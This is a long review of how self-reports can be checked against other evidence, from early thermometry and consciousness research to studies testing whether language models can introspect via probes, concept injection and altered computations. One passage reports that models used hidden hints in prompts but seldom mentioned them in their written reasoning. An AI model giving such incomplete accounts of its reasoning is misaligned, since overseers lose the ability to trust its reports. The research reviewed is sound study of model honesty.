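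These replies address whether it is reasonable for the forecaster to be certain, but they don't make her certainty evidence. The forecasters who said 90% and 10% had equally good theoretical grounds for being certain, and someone had to count the rainy days to find out which of them was calibrated.

### Testing thermometers without a true thermometer

Early thermometer makers also had no ground truth. To check a thermometer, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer they already trusted. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they made progress.

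The people who first measured temperature began with their own sense of hot and cold. Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* draws on Chang's account to explain why this was reasonable. People knew that their sensations were sometimes wrong but had no reason to think them wrong in most ordinary situations. They gained a little trust in the first instruments, called thermoscopes, because these agreed with sensation in those situations.

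Later, people came to trust thermoscopes more than their sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. Michel explains that we can recognize the mistake without knowing the true temperature, because the same water can't be both warm and cold. Thermoscopes didn't contradict themselves like this. They did as well as sensation where people had reason to trust sensation, and better where people had no such reason. Michel uses this history to defend testing fallible procedures against one another, called concordance calibration, in consciousness research.

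McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, objects that the bucket example doesn't show an instrument correcting the sensations that first justified it. The two hands give contradictory sensations, so we would know that something was wrong even without a thermometer. The objection to the example is fair, but the contradiction shows only that at least one hand is misleading. A thermometer whose readings have matched sensation elsewhere gives a reason to think that the water is lukewarm. The case for trusting it over sensation depends both on its agreement with most sensations and on the conflict among a few of them.

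Sensation was too coarse to show which kind of thermometer was most accurate. Makers could set mercury and alcohol thermometers to read 0° in melting ice and 100° in steam, but the two would disagree in between. In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° should give a mixture at 50°, so the best thermometer would read closest to 50°. But this assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, and nobody could check that without a trustworthy thermometer.

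In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that required much less theory. Since a thing has only one temperature at a time, all thermometers of a good type should give the same reading in the same place. He therefore compared thermometers of each type with one another. Mercury thermometers that agreed at 0° and 100° could differ by several degrees above 300°, because different kinds of glass expand differently when heated. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he chose air as his standard.

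Regnault's test is circular in a sense, since he judged thermometers by their own readings. But unlike Roxanne's gauge, the thermometers could fail their test, and some did. When two thermometers differ by six degrees in the same bath, at least one must be wrong by three degrees or more, whatever the true temperature is.

Thermometers that pass Regnault's test can still share an error, as judges can. Suppose every thermometer of one type shows T²/100 when the true temperature is T. They would all read 0° in melting ice and 100° in steam, and they would always agree with one another, but at 50° they would all read 25°. Regnault knew that air thermometers had passed his test, but he didn't know whether they showed the true temperature. Physicists could work out how far the readings were from the true temperature only after William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in a way that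 didn't depend on any particular substance.

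## Can reports about private experience be checked?

Regnault could put several thermometers in the same bath and compare their readings. Nobody can do this with an experience, because only one person has it. If a woman says she glimpsed a flash, a researcher can measure the flash and record her other answers and her brain activity, but can't observe her experience of it. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) that nobody has a "consciousness-meter" or knows how to build one.

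Many philosophers think we accept signs of experience other than reports only because they match what people report. For example, we treat good performance on a visual test as a sign of conscious sight because, in our own case, seeing something and being able to respond to it go together. It is therefore unclear how performance could ever show that a report is wrong.

Researchers call performance scores such as d′ objective measures of awareness, and people's descriptions of their experience subjective measures. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, a common subjective measure, has four levels: no experience, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear one. The two kinds of measure have given conflicting results since the first experiments. In the late 19th century, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow felt two slightly different pressures on a finger and judged which was stronger.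 Even when they reported no difference, they chose correctly more often than chance.

### People who deny seeing what they can identify

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Some people with this damage can still detect, locate and identify things in the blind area, although they say they see nothing there. This condition is called blindsight.

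McKilliam describes two opposing interpretations of blindsight. Brown, Lau and LeDoux accept patients' reports of not seeing and take blindsight as evidence of powerful unconscious processing. Phillips thinks the patients have poor but conscious vision, which they don't acknowledge. A theory of consciousness therefore has to explain either how people can identify things without experiencing them, or why they deny experiences they have.

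A strict standard for saying "seen" could produce similar results. Suppose a woman's d′ for a faint light is 1.5, and she says "seen" only when her impression is 3 standard deviations above the average for a blank screen. She will deny seeing the light on 93% of the trials in which it appears. But if she has to say which of two displays contained the light, she will be right 86% of the time. These figures don't show whether she experienced the lights she denied seeing.

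Reports and performance also conflict in Anton syndrome, but most people find it easy to decide which to believe. Patients have severe visual loss after damage to the back of the brain, but deny that anything is wrong and describe their surroundings with invented details. Anyone can check that the descriptions don't match the room. It is harder to tell whether the patients have visual experiences of some other kind, such as vivid mental images.

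### Why sceptics think nobody can find the errors

Elizabeth Irvine argued in *Old Problems with New Measures in the Science of Consciousness* (2012) that researchers can't identify errors in reports if reports are their only way of studying experience. Suppose two people watch the same faint flash, and one reports a glimpse while the other reports nothing. The second may have a stricter standard for what counts as a glimpse, or may have had a different experience. We can't call either report biased without knowing what each person experienced. Irvine concludes that without a second method, "even extreme biases cannot be discounted as bad".

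Repeating a question doesn't show whether a report about private experience is accurate. If someone calls the same image clear on one trial and blurred on the next, the reports could both be right, because her experience may have changed. If she gives contradictory answers about Australia's capital, at least one must be wrong, because the capital stays the same.

An alternative would be to find out how people produce their reports and correct for anything that distorts them. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) doubts that there is a single process to study. He thinks people form judgements about their experience from whatever is available, as visitors to a science fair might understand a poster by reading it, listening to the presenter and guessing what would make sense.

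His example is looking at a tree and judging that he has a greenish visual experience. Someone standing next to him could reach the same conclusion, knowing that the leaves are green and that he isn't colour-blind. He knows these things too, and this knowledge probably contributes to his judgement. Expectations can also mislead. If he sees a friend move behind him with a red-hot poker and then feels a touch on his neck, he may judge that he feels heat even if the friend touched him with an ice cube.

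A judgement can also change the experience it describes. While writing, Schwitzgebel notices his pursed lips and tight chest and decides that he is anxious about his deadline. He suspects that he may at first have felt only a vague tension, partly from too much coffee, and that considering the deadline as an explanation turned the tension into anxiety about it.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), Schwitzgebel claims that people make gross errors about their current experience even when they reflect carefully, but he accepts that some features of visual experience are too obvious to miss.

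In later work, Irvine argued that we can't rely much on reports, even if some of them are right. Thermometer makers calibrated against fixed points such as melting ice, and she thinks reports have none. Suppose a triangle appears for a twentieth of a second. Someone who only has to say whether anything appeared may find this easy and rate the image as very clear. The same person may rate it as unclear if the task is to tell triangles from squares. Even what people call "no experience" can depend on the task and the reward.

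Irvine adds that researchers trust reports that agree with other evidence and ignore those that don't. If so, the other evidence determines what they believe, and reports can't settle a dispute such as the one about blindsight.

### Comparing reports with performance

Michel replies that a measure doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to help correct another one. He illustrates this approach, concordance calibration, with the history of the thermometer. For consciousness, he begins with two plausible principles. The first is that the better someone's perceptual system extracts usable information about a thing, the more likely she is to be conscious of it, which supports performance measures. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, which supports reports.

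In his example, a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen for three seconds at a time, and the participant presses a button when she sees it. Her performance is surely a better sign of what she sees than an irrelevant measure such as how often she blinks. If her ratings on some scale bore no relation to her performance, the researcher would have a reason to distrust that scale.

In blindsight, performance conflicts with the second principle, since patients who consciously saw the objects would probably be able to say so. Michel therefore distrusts performance in that case. A scale that follows performance in ordinary cases, and also fits what people can tell us in unusual ones, would then be more accurate than performance. This answers Irvine's complaint that researchers could use performance and ignore the reports. Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness makes it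 impossible for researchers to calibrate their measures, not that they have finished doing so.

McKilliam agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument doesn't answer the most serious doubts. Michel sides with blindsight patients' reports because people can usually tell what they experience, but the dispute is about whether these patients can. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and we have no other evidence, we should believe neither. Researchers may instead choose the measure that suits the theory of consciousness they already prefer.

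A second doubt is whether performance should overrule an introspective report. This seems strange if we accept performance as a sign of consciousness only because it matches our own experience. Overgaard and Sandberg, whom McKilliam quotes, argue that such a measure "cannot have any higher precision than the introspective observation/report".

This seems too strong. Suppose people's reports about whether they have mental images are right 90% of the time, and some bodily response occurs in everyone who has such images and in nobody else. A researcher who accepts the response because it agrees with 90% of the reports would have a better measure than the reports. But she couldn't tell this from the agreement rate, which would be the same if the reports were perfect and the response were wrong 10% of the time.

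A second bodily response could help a researcher check reports of conscious imagery. If the two responses always agree with each other and each agrees with 90% of the reports, the simplest explanation is that 10% of the reports are wrong. But the responses may have a common cause other than conscious imagery, just as judges may agree because they all recall the same popular belief.

### Mental images

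McKilliam's method repeatedly uses inference to the best explanation. Researchers start by trusting reports provisionally, then look for abilities and brain processes that go with them. If one underlying mechanism best explains these connections, they can use evidence of that mechanism to judge a disputed report. At each stage, they accept the explanation that best accounts for all the evidence, even if that means rejecting some of the reports they started with.

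He applies the method to mental imagery. When he imagines his house from the street, he has an experience like weak seeing. Other people say they have no visual experience when they try to imagine something, a condition called aphantasia. Psychologists usually measure the difference with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine scenes and rate how vivid they are, from no image to as vivid as normal vision. Since nobody can compare two people's images directly, either group could be wrong, or both could be right about themselves.

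Researchers have found several effects that correlate with people's reports about their mental imagery. If one eye sees green stripes and the other sees red ones, most people see the two colours alternately. Imagining green stripes beforehand makes green more likely to appear first. Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people who reported having no imagery, a condition called aphantasia. In another study, people with aphantasia had a weaker fear response than other people, measured by skin conductance, when they read frightening stories, but not when they saw frightening pictures. In a third, their pupils responded normally to bright and dark objects they saw but not to ones they imagined.

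The evidence is mixed. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they usually take longer the further they have to rotate it in their minds. One study found the same pattern in people with low imagery scores. They may have used another strategy, as people with aphantasia often say they do.

Suppose McKilliam reports imagery but shows none of the three bodily effects. The experiments may have gone wrong, or the effects may be unrelated to imagery. But if researchers can't find a fault in the experiments, and the second explanation doesn't explain the pattern in everyone else, the best remaining explanation may be that he is mistaken about his own experience.

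This conclusion requires strong evidence when it is about one person. Suppose each effect is absent in 10% of people with imagery and 90% of people without it, and that 1 in 100 people who report imagery is wrong. If someone who reports imagery fails one test, the chance that she is wrong is about 8%. If she fails all three, and the tests are independent, the chance is 88%. It falls to 42% if only 1 in 1,000 such reports is wrong. The three failures would be much weaker evidence if they had a single cause, such as her not following the instruction to imagine anything.

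The reverse case, in which someone reports having no imagery but shows all three effects, is harder to interpret. The person could be wrong about their experience or could have unconscious imagery. In one experiment, people who tried not to imagine a red apple were still more likely to see red first. The philosopher Bence Nanay takes this as strong evidence of unconscious imagery, but the participants may have consciously imagined the apple despite trying not to.

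McKilliam proposes looking for a third group of people, who have only unconscious imagery and differ from the other two groups in their thinking or brain activity. If a thorough search finds no such group, he would conclude that the person's report is wrong. If the group exists, researchers can check whether she belongs to it.

Finding a third group might not settle the question. Its members might have unconscious images, or conscious images that they can't notice or report, and either could show up as a difference in brain activity. The same difficulty arises in blindsight. In most people, experience, performance and report go together, so we can't tell from the connections among them which one a brain process is most closely tied to when they diverge. McKilliam's method also assumes, as he openly states, that experience is systematically related to cognition and the brain. Many scientists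 would accept this, but the assumption alone doesn't establish which relation holds.

### Correcting for known distortions

Michel replies to Schwitzgebel that researchers don't need a complete model of introspection. Many errors are random, such as pressing the wrong button, and largely cancel out over hundreds of trials. Even a consistent personal bias may cancel out across a group, if some people are too cautious and others too bold. Researchers only have to model the errors that push most people in the same direction. In a method Michel calls model calibration, they predict what people would report with and without such an error, then check which prediction fits the actual reports.

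In a 2010 experiment by Fleming and Dolan, participants briefly saw a string of letters, decided whether it was a word, and then bet either £5 or 50p on their answer. A high bet should indicate that the participant saw the letters well. But people who dislike losing money may bet low even when they are fairly sure.

Someone who gives gains and losses equal weight should bet £5 whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose instead that losses feel twice as bad as equal gains feel good. If she is 60% sure, the value of a £5 bet to her is

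0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 × 5 = −1,

compared with −0.1 for a 50p bet. She will therefore bet 50p, although the £5 bet would on average win more money. She will bet £5 only if she is more than two-thirds sure, so her low bets could make her seem less aware of the letters than she was.

Fleming and Dolan compared people's bets with those of two simulated participants, one of whom was averse to losses. The loss-averse simulated participant closely matched people's behaviour, and the researchers could estimate how strongly loss aversion affected each person. Other researchers then designed versions of the test without losses.

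This shows that modelling can expose a distortion in a report. However, the model predicts how people should bet given their chance of being right. Fleming and Dolan could estimate that chance because they knew which strings were words. To use the bets to measure experience, we must also assume that people bet high when they consciously see the letters. But in Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' experiments, confidence changed even when people's drawings suggested that the lines looked the same.

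Researchers also disagree about what awareness scales measure. Michel argues that the Perceptual Awareness Scale measures how clear a perception is rather than how conscious the person is of it. Someone who takes off her glasses, for example, might be fully conscious of a blurred image. Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues, in *No validity without a theory*, reply that this objection depends on a theory of consciousness. According to the theory behind the scale, experience comes in degrees of clarity, so clarity is the right thing to measure. If their reply is right, calibrating the scale can't settle the disagreement between the theories.

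### How cautious answers change the results

Researchers studying how the brain produces conscious experience often show people the same faint image many times and compare brain activity when the participants say "seen" and "unseen". In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues examined what happens when participants become more or less willing to say "seen".

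Suppose ten trials produce brain signals with strengths from 1 to 10, and the participant says "seen" when the signal reaches her cut-off.

| Cut-off for "seen" | Average signal, "seen" | Average signal, "unseen" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (lenient) | 7 | 2 |
| 8 (strict) | 9 | 4 |

When a participant is strict about reporting "seen", the average for "seen" trials rises because only the strongest signals remain, so strictness does not make the estimate of conscious processing more cautious. The average for "unseen" trials also rises, because they now include some fairly strong signals. A researcher could mistake this second rise for more unconscious processing, although the ten signals are the same.

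Fahrenfort and colleagues found this effect in simulations and in two experiments that recorded electrical brain activity while changing how readily people said "seen". A stricter standard increased the measured effects of both conscious and unconscious processing, and a more lenient one reduced them. Using the Perceptual Awareness Scale did not prevent these changes. Further simulations showed that the experimental context determines which of the two effects changes more.

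This weakens one of Michel's reasons for optimism. He points out that an imperfect measure can still be good enough to compare two conditions if its errors are the same in both. But a treatment that makes people more cautious about saying "seen" could appear to reduce their awareness and increase their unconscious processing without doing either.

Sandberg and Overgaard criticize the paper in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*. According to one of the comment's peer reviewers, they object that researchers already knew the limits of subjective reports. They also argue that the paper neglects earlier work and that its experiments used punishments and altered instructions too extreme to represent normal practice. The same reviewer suggests that the scale may still distinguish clear experiences from vague ones even if the boundary of "no experience"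 moves. A second reviewer thinks the comment mistakes some of the paper's assumptions for its main findings.

The problem will arise whenever two groups or conditions differ in how readily people say "seen". The objection about extreme manipulations only affects how large we should expect the problem to be in ordinary experiments.

### An answer key for a private decision

People can also be wrong about their own recent decisions. In choice-blindness experiments, participants choose which of two faces they find more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes shows them the other face as if they had chosen it. Many don't notice the switch, and they explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. The experimenter can detect the mistake because she saw the original choice.

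Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tested this with a decision that no onlooker could see. Thirty participants looked at a half-transparent face and spiral superimposed on a screen, and in each five-second trial they chose which one to attend to. The researchers had to infer these choices from the participants' brain activity, whereas experimenters can plant a known pattern inside a language model, as Lindsey did.

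The researchers made images of a face and a spiral fade in and out of visual noise 1.875 times a second, with the face clearest when the spiral was faintest. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp follows these changes more closely for the image a person attends to. In 30 training trials, the researchers told each participant which image to attend to. They then fitted a model that combined the signals from 64 electrodes to reconstruct that image's rhythm. In the main experiment, the computer compared the reconstructed rhythm with those of the face and the spiral, and took the closer match as the participant's choice.

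After each trial, participants saw a cue that supposedly showed which image they had attended to. On 75% of trials it matched the computer's estimate, and on the rest it showed the other image. The researchers had warned participants that some cues would be deceptive. On some trials, they then asked participants which image they had attended to and how confident they were. The table shows how often the report matched the computer's estimate.

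| Cue | High confidence | Low confidence | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Deceptive | 46% | 66% | 57% |

People's confident answers were more often right than their unsure ones when cues were informative, but less often right when cues were deceptive. Misleading evidence had apparently reversed the usual relation between confidence and accuracy. Participants were more likely to follow a deceptive cue when the brain signals behind their choice were weak or variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine what they can tell about their own decision with outside information, and rely more on outside information when the internal evidence is poor.

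However, the answer key was itself often wrong. When the researchers tested their model on training trials, it identified the right image only 78% of the time. If it did equally well in the main experiment, and its errors were unrelated to the reports, we can estimate how often participants were really right. Let a be their accuracy when the cue was true and b their accuracy when it was false. The computer's mistakes made some "informative" cues false and some "deceptive" ones true, so

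0.78a + 0.22(1 − b) = 0.71

0.78b + 0.22(1 − a) = 0.57.

This gives an accuracy of 82% with true cues and 68% with false ones. The cues still make a difference of 14 points, but people resist false cues more often than the original figures suggest. The difference is fairly reliable because the researchers chose in advance which trials would have false cues, so the computer's mistakes should have been equally common in both conditions. In a smaller test with 16 of the participants, accuracy without a cue fell between these two figures.

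The reversal in confidence is less secure. A participant could always know which image she attended to and simply be more confident when the cue agrees with her. In 100 "deceptive" trials, the computer is right 78 times. The cue then contradicts her, so she gives a correct report with low confidence. In the other 22, the computer is wrong and the cue happens to be true, so she gives a correct report with high confidence, but the key marks it wrong. Her confidence would therefore seem to be highest when she was mistaken, even though all her reports were correct.

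Rebouillat and colleagues acknowledge that the computer could misread a choice, especially if the participant switched images late in the trial. Their results held when they removed trials with possible late switches. In the practice trials, where the researchers knew which image participants were supposed to attend to, the signal was no stronger when the computer was right than when it was wrong. This supports their conclusion about weak internal evidence, although there were only 20 practice trials per person. Neither check rules out that errors in the key caused some of the reversal.

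The method also assumes that a model trained on instructed choices works for freely made ones. The key covers only which image a participant attended to, so the researchers could not have used it to check a report that the face had seemed unusually vivid.

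## Can a language model's statements about itself be tested against its behaviour and internals?

Rebouillat and colleagues had to infer a private decision from electrodes on the scalp, and their computer often inferred it incorrectly. Researchers with full access to a language model can record its internal activity directly, run the same text through it again, and change one part of the computation at a time. They can therefore check a model's statements about itself in ways that nobody can check a person's.

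A language model's statements about itself need to be checked against its behaviour and internals because they are weak evidence on their own. A model learns from human writing, which is full of descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so it can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not it has one. Developers then train it further on how to answer, including on questions about itself, and this can make a large difference to what it says. Lindsey asked Claude models whether they noticed an artificially planted thought. In 100 trials where he had planted nothing, the versions that Anthropic offers to the public never claimed to notice one. Some variants of the same models, which Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests, often did.

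Researchers can ask whether a model's statement about itself matches its behaviour, whether the model has more information about itself than an outsider could get, and whether the state it describes causes the statement. Each question is harder to answer than the one before.

### Does the model do what it says?

The simplest check compares a model's self-description with its choices. In a study that Lindsey reviews, Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options. When asked how they tended to choose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

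Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using random weights for the options' features, then tested whether the models could report those weights. For example, a washing machine's quietness might have a weight of 100 and its price a weight of −50, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. A machine with a quietness of 0.9 and a price of 0.8 scores 90 − 40 = 50. One with a quietness of 0.5 and a price of 0.2 scores 50 − 10 = 40, so the model should choose the first. The models reported their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and became more accurate with training.

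The weights have to be random because common sense could otherwise explain a match between what a model says and what it chooses. A model that says it prefers quiet washing machines, and chooses them, may only be repeating what most people prefer. Atkinson and colleagues found, with the same kind of task, that all but the smallest of their models described their preferences better than chance before any training on those preferences, probably for this reason.

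*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) notes that Han and colleagues found a gap between how models describe their personalities and how they behave. According to Lindsey, Laine and colleagues found that several models could predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts fairly well, but were barely better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well.

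Models also leave out the real reasons for their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hid hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of cases in their written reasoning. The researchers could detect the omission because they had planted the hints themselves.

A mismatch between a model's self-description and its behaviour or internals shows that the description is wrong, but a match is harder to interpret because the model may have based the description on general knowledge or on reading its own earlier answers.

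### When the question changes the state

A model may make no choices that can be compared with its reports of moods and similar states. Martorell and Bianchi instead compared models' ratings of these states with the models' internal activity. They studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each, using another model to play the user.

The researchers built a probe, a formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score, for each of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had the model answer neutral questions as if it were happy and then as if it were sad, and subtracted the average sad activity from the average happy activity. The result is a "happy" direction, and a later response scores high if its activity points that way. When the researchers pushed the activity in that direction,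 a separate judge model also rated the responses as happier.

After each response, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was. They left the question and the rating out of the rest of the conversation. The table shows how many standard deviations the ratings changed for each standard deviation of change in the probe score. Each range covers the averages for the four states.

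| When the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| During the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next response, without the question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The ratings therefore reflected the state after the question better than the state the question was about. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings of all three rose.

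Asking the question also moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its value after the user's real next message. Schwitzgebel similarly thought his own anxiety might have grown when he tried to explain it. But in the models, a question about the length of the last response moved the score just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings.

The ratings did depend on internal activity. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted the activity along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings were a poor guide to which state had changed. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give about 8, though a finer comparison did show some preference for the right probe. Models' ratings of themselves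 were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant", even though "the assistant" refers to the model itself.

The probes may measure the tone of a response rather than a separate mood, and probe readings taken after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Even if the probes measure only tone, the ratings fail a modest test, because they barely follow the tone of the response the model has just written. Larger models were no better at reporting their state before the question, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

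### Does the model know more than an outsider?

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider who has the same public evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. The researchers concluded that the first model was using information that its behaviour didn't reveal.

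Similarity could also explain this result. A model tends to be good at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. Suppose that models which agree with the target on 70%, 80% and 90% of questions predict its answers correctly 56%, 64% and 72% of the time. If the trend continues, a model that always agrees with the target should predict its answers correctly 80% of the time. If the target predicts its own answers with 80% accuracy, that isn't evidence of special access, but if it reaches 90%, similarity doesn't explain the extra 10 points.

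Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity in this way. They chose grammar because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which gives a measure of its linguistic knowledge that doesn't depend on asking it. For example, a tester can compare the probabilities of "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", then separately ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If the model has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than a similar model's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they didn't. Song and colleagues also note that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

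Lindsey thinks that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, because they can use the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing. A person asked what she would say if someone asked for the capital of France can think of the capital of France, and so predict her answer correctly without examining how she arrived at it.

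Later evidence is also mixed. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which a model needed much less training data to explain its own computations than a different model needed to explain them. This is consistent with privileged access, but the model may also have needed less data because the activity was already in its own format.

### What must cause the report?

According to Martorell and Bianchi's summary, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed that a self-report is introspective if an internal state causes it. This definition doesn't mention outsiders. Comsa and Shanahan considered a model that infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a high temperature, the model writes strange text. If it reads this text and concludes that its temperature is high, the temperature has caused the report through the text.

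Song and other colleagues objected that another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion, and argued that introspection requires privileged access as well as a causal link. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, call the causal definition "thin" and the one that also requires privileged access "thick". The causal definition rules out a model that describes itself correctly only because it learned the words in training. But a report that meets this definition may add nothing to what a tester could learn by reading the text.

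Lindsey's definition is closer to the thick one. Besides accuracy and grounding, he requires that the state influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates activity that makes a model say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that word has become more likely. The report is true, but the model didn't recognize its state before describing it. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

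### Planting a concept

To test whether a state causes a report, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. They also know the right answer, because they made the change. Lindsey used a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activity when it received the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation:

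new activity = old activity + strength × concept pattern.

In that conversation, he told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for that concept. The last condition excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

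Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, which meant planting the concept about two-thirds of the way through the model's successive stages of processing, called layers. If it reported 20% of planted thoughts and never gave a false alarm, the area under the curve for telling the two kinds of trial apart would be

area = ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2 = 0.5 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.60.

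The model's "yes" would be much more informative than its "no". Suppose half the trials contain a planted thought, and the model detects 20% of the planted thoughts. Even if the real false-alarm rate is 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm can't rule out, a "yes" is right 0.20 / 0.23 = 87% of the time. But after a "no", there is still a 45% chance that the researcher planted a thought.

Planting any concept might make a model more likely to say "yes". To check this, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say "yes" more often. A planted concept might also make the model more likely to talk about that concept, and claiming to notice a thought would be an easy way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It still reported a planted thought in 18%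 of 50 trials.

The model did much worse when he didn't mention planted thoughts beforehand. He asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and planting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Neither model gave a false alarm in 80 trials in total without a planted concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of planted concepts but correctly identified only 1% to 14%.

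When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had some idea of what the planted concept was, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it in meaning, but they weren't. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

Even correct guesses may not come from introspection, because planting "bread" makes a model more likely to produce the word "bread" whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald found that when they stopped planting the concept just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected the disturbance almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the planting was at later layers. Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the response, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. This suggests that the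 model first detects something unusual and often names the concept only after the continuing disturbance has made the right word more likely.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem that Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett think the best existing test against this is whether a model notices a planted thought, because the planted pattern, for bread for example, has no direct connection with the idea that somebody has planted a thought.

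That defence assumes that the disturbance doesn't produce "yes" in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald found that disturbed models had little general tendency to say "yes", but did tend to say it to questions similar to the original. At many layers, a disturbed model was as likely to say that another model had a planted thought as to say that it had one itself. Even in one of the better settings, in 29% of trials Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own planted thoughts more often than this in these settings, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. But a tester who only compared disturbed trials with undisturbed ones would overestimate how much the model detects.

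A better question would have a right answer that the planted concept doesn't make more likely. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks the model to name the position in the text that the researchers altered, or to answer "none" if they altered nothing. The researchers can score these answers without interpreting a free description.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports taught models to bypass the signal they were supposed to report. Changing the signal during training corrected this, presumably because bypassing it then produced wrong answers.

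### Eight models that could not report a change

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used stricter controls on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered part of a model's computation while the model worked on a standard test question, and asked the model whether anything had changed. He compared its reports with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing, and from runs with random alterations. He also used a separate copy of the model as an outside observer, giving it only the visible text.

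No model distinguished real alterations from sham ones. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 matched pairs of runs from two models, the area under the curve was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara estimates that any real advantage over guessing was less than 0.0015. Many answers could not be scored, and counting them as no evidence of a change, rather than excluding them, moved the result slightly below chance.

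The models' activity did contain the missing information. The table shows four ways of telling altered runs from unaltered ones in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in the largest experiment.

| Source | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no report | Area 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Its confidence in that report | Area 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A probe of its internal activity | 96% right | 50% |
| A copy trained to report such changes | 200 of 200 right | 50% |

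The copy was trained on the same kind of alteration, so its perfect score shows only that the test can detect the ability in a model that has it.

In two of the eight models, confidence predicted whether the report was right, with areas under the curve of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, so it was right in every sham run and wrong in every altered one. Its average confidence was 86% in sham runs and 62% in altered ones. The 0.647 therefore measures how well Qwen's confidence distinguished the two kinds of run, not whether Qwen could recognize errors among otherwise similar reports.

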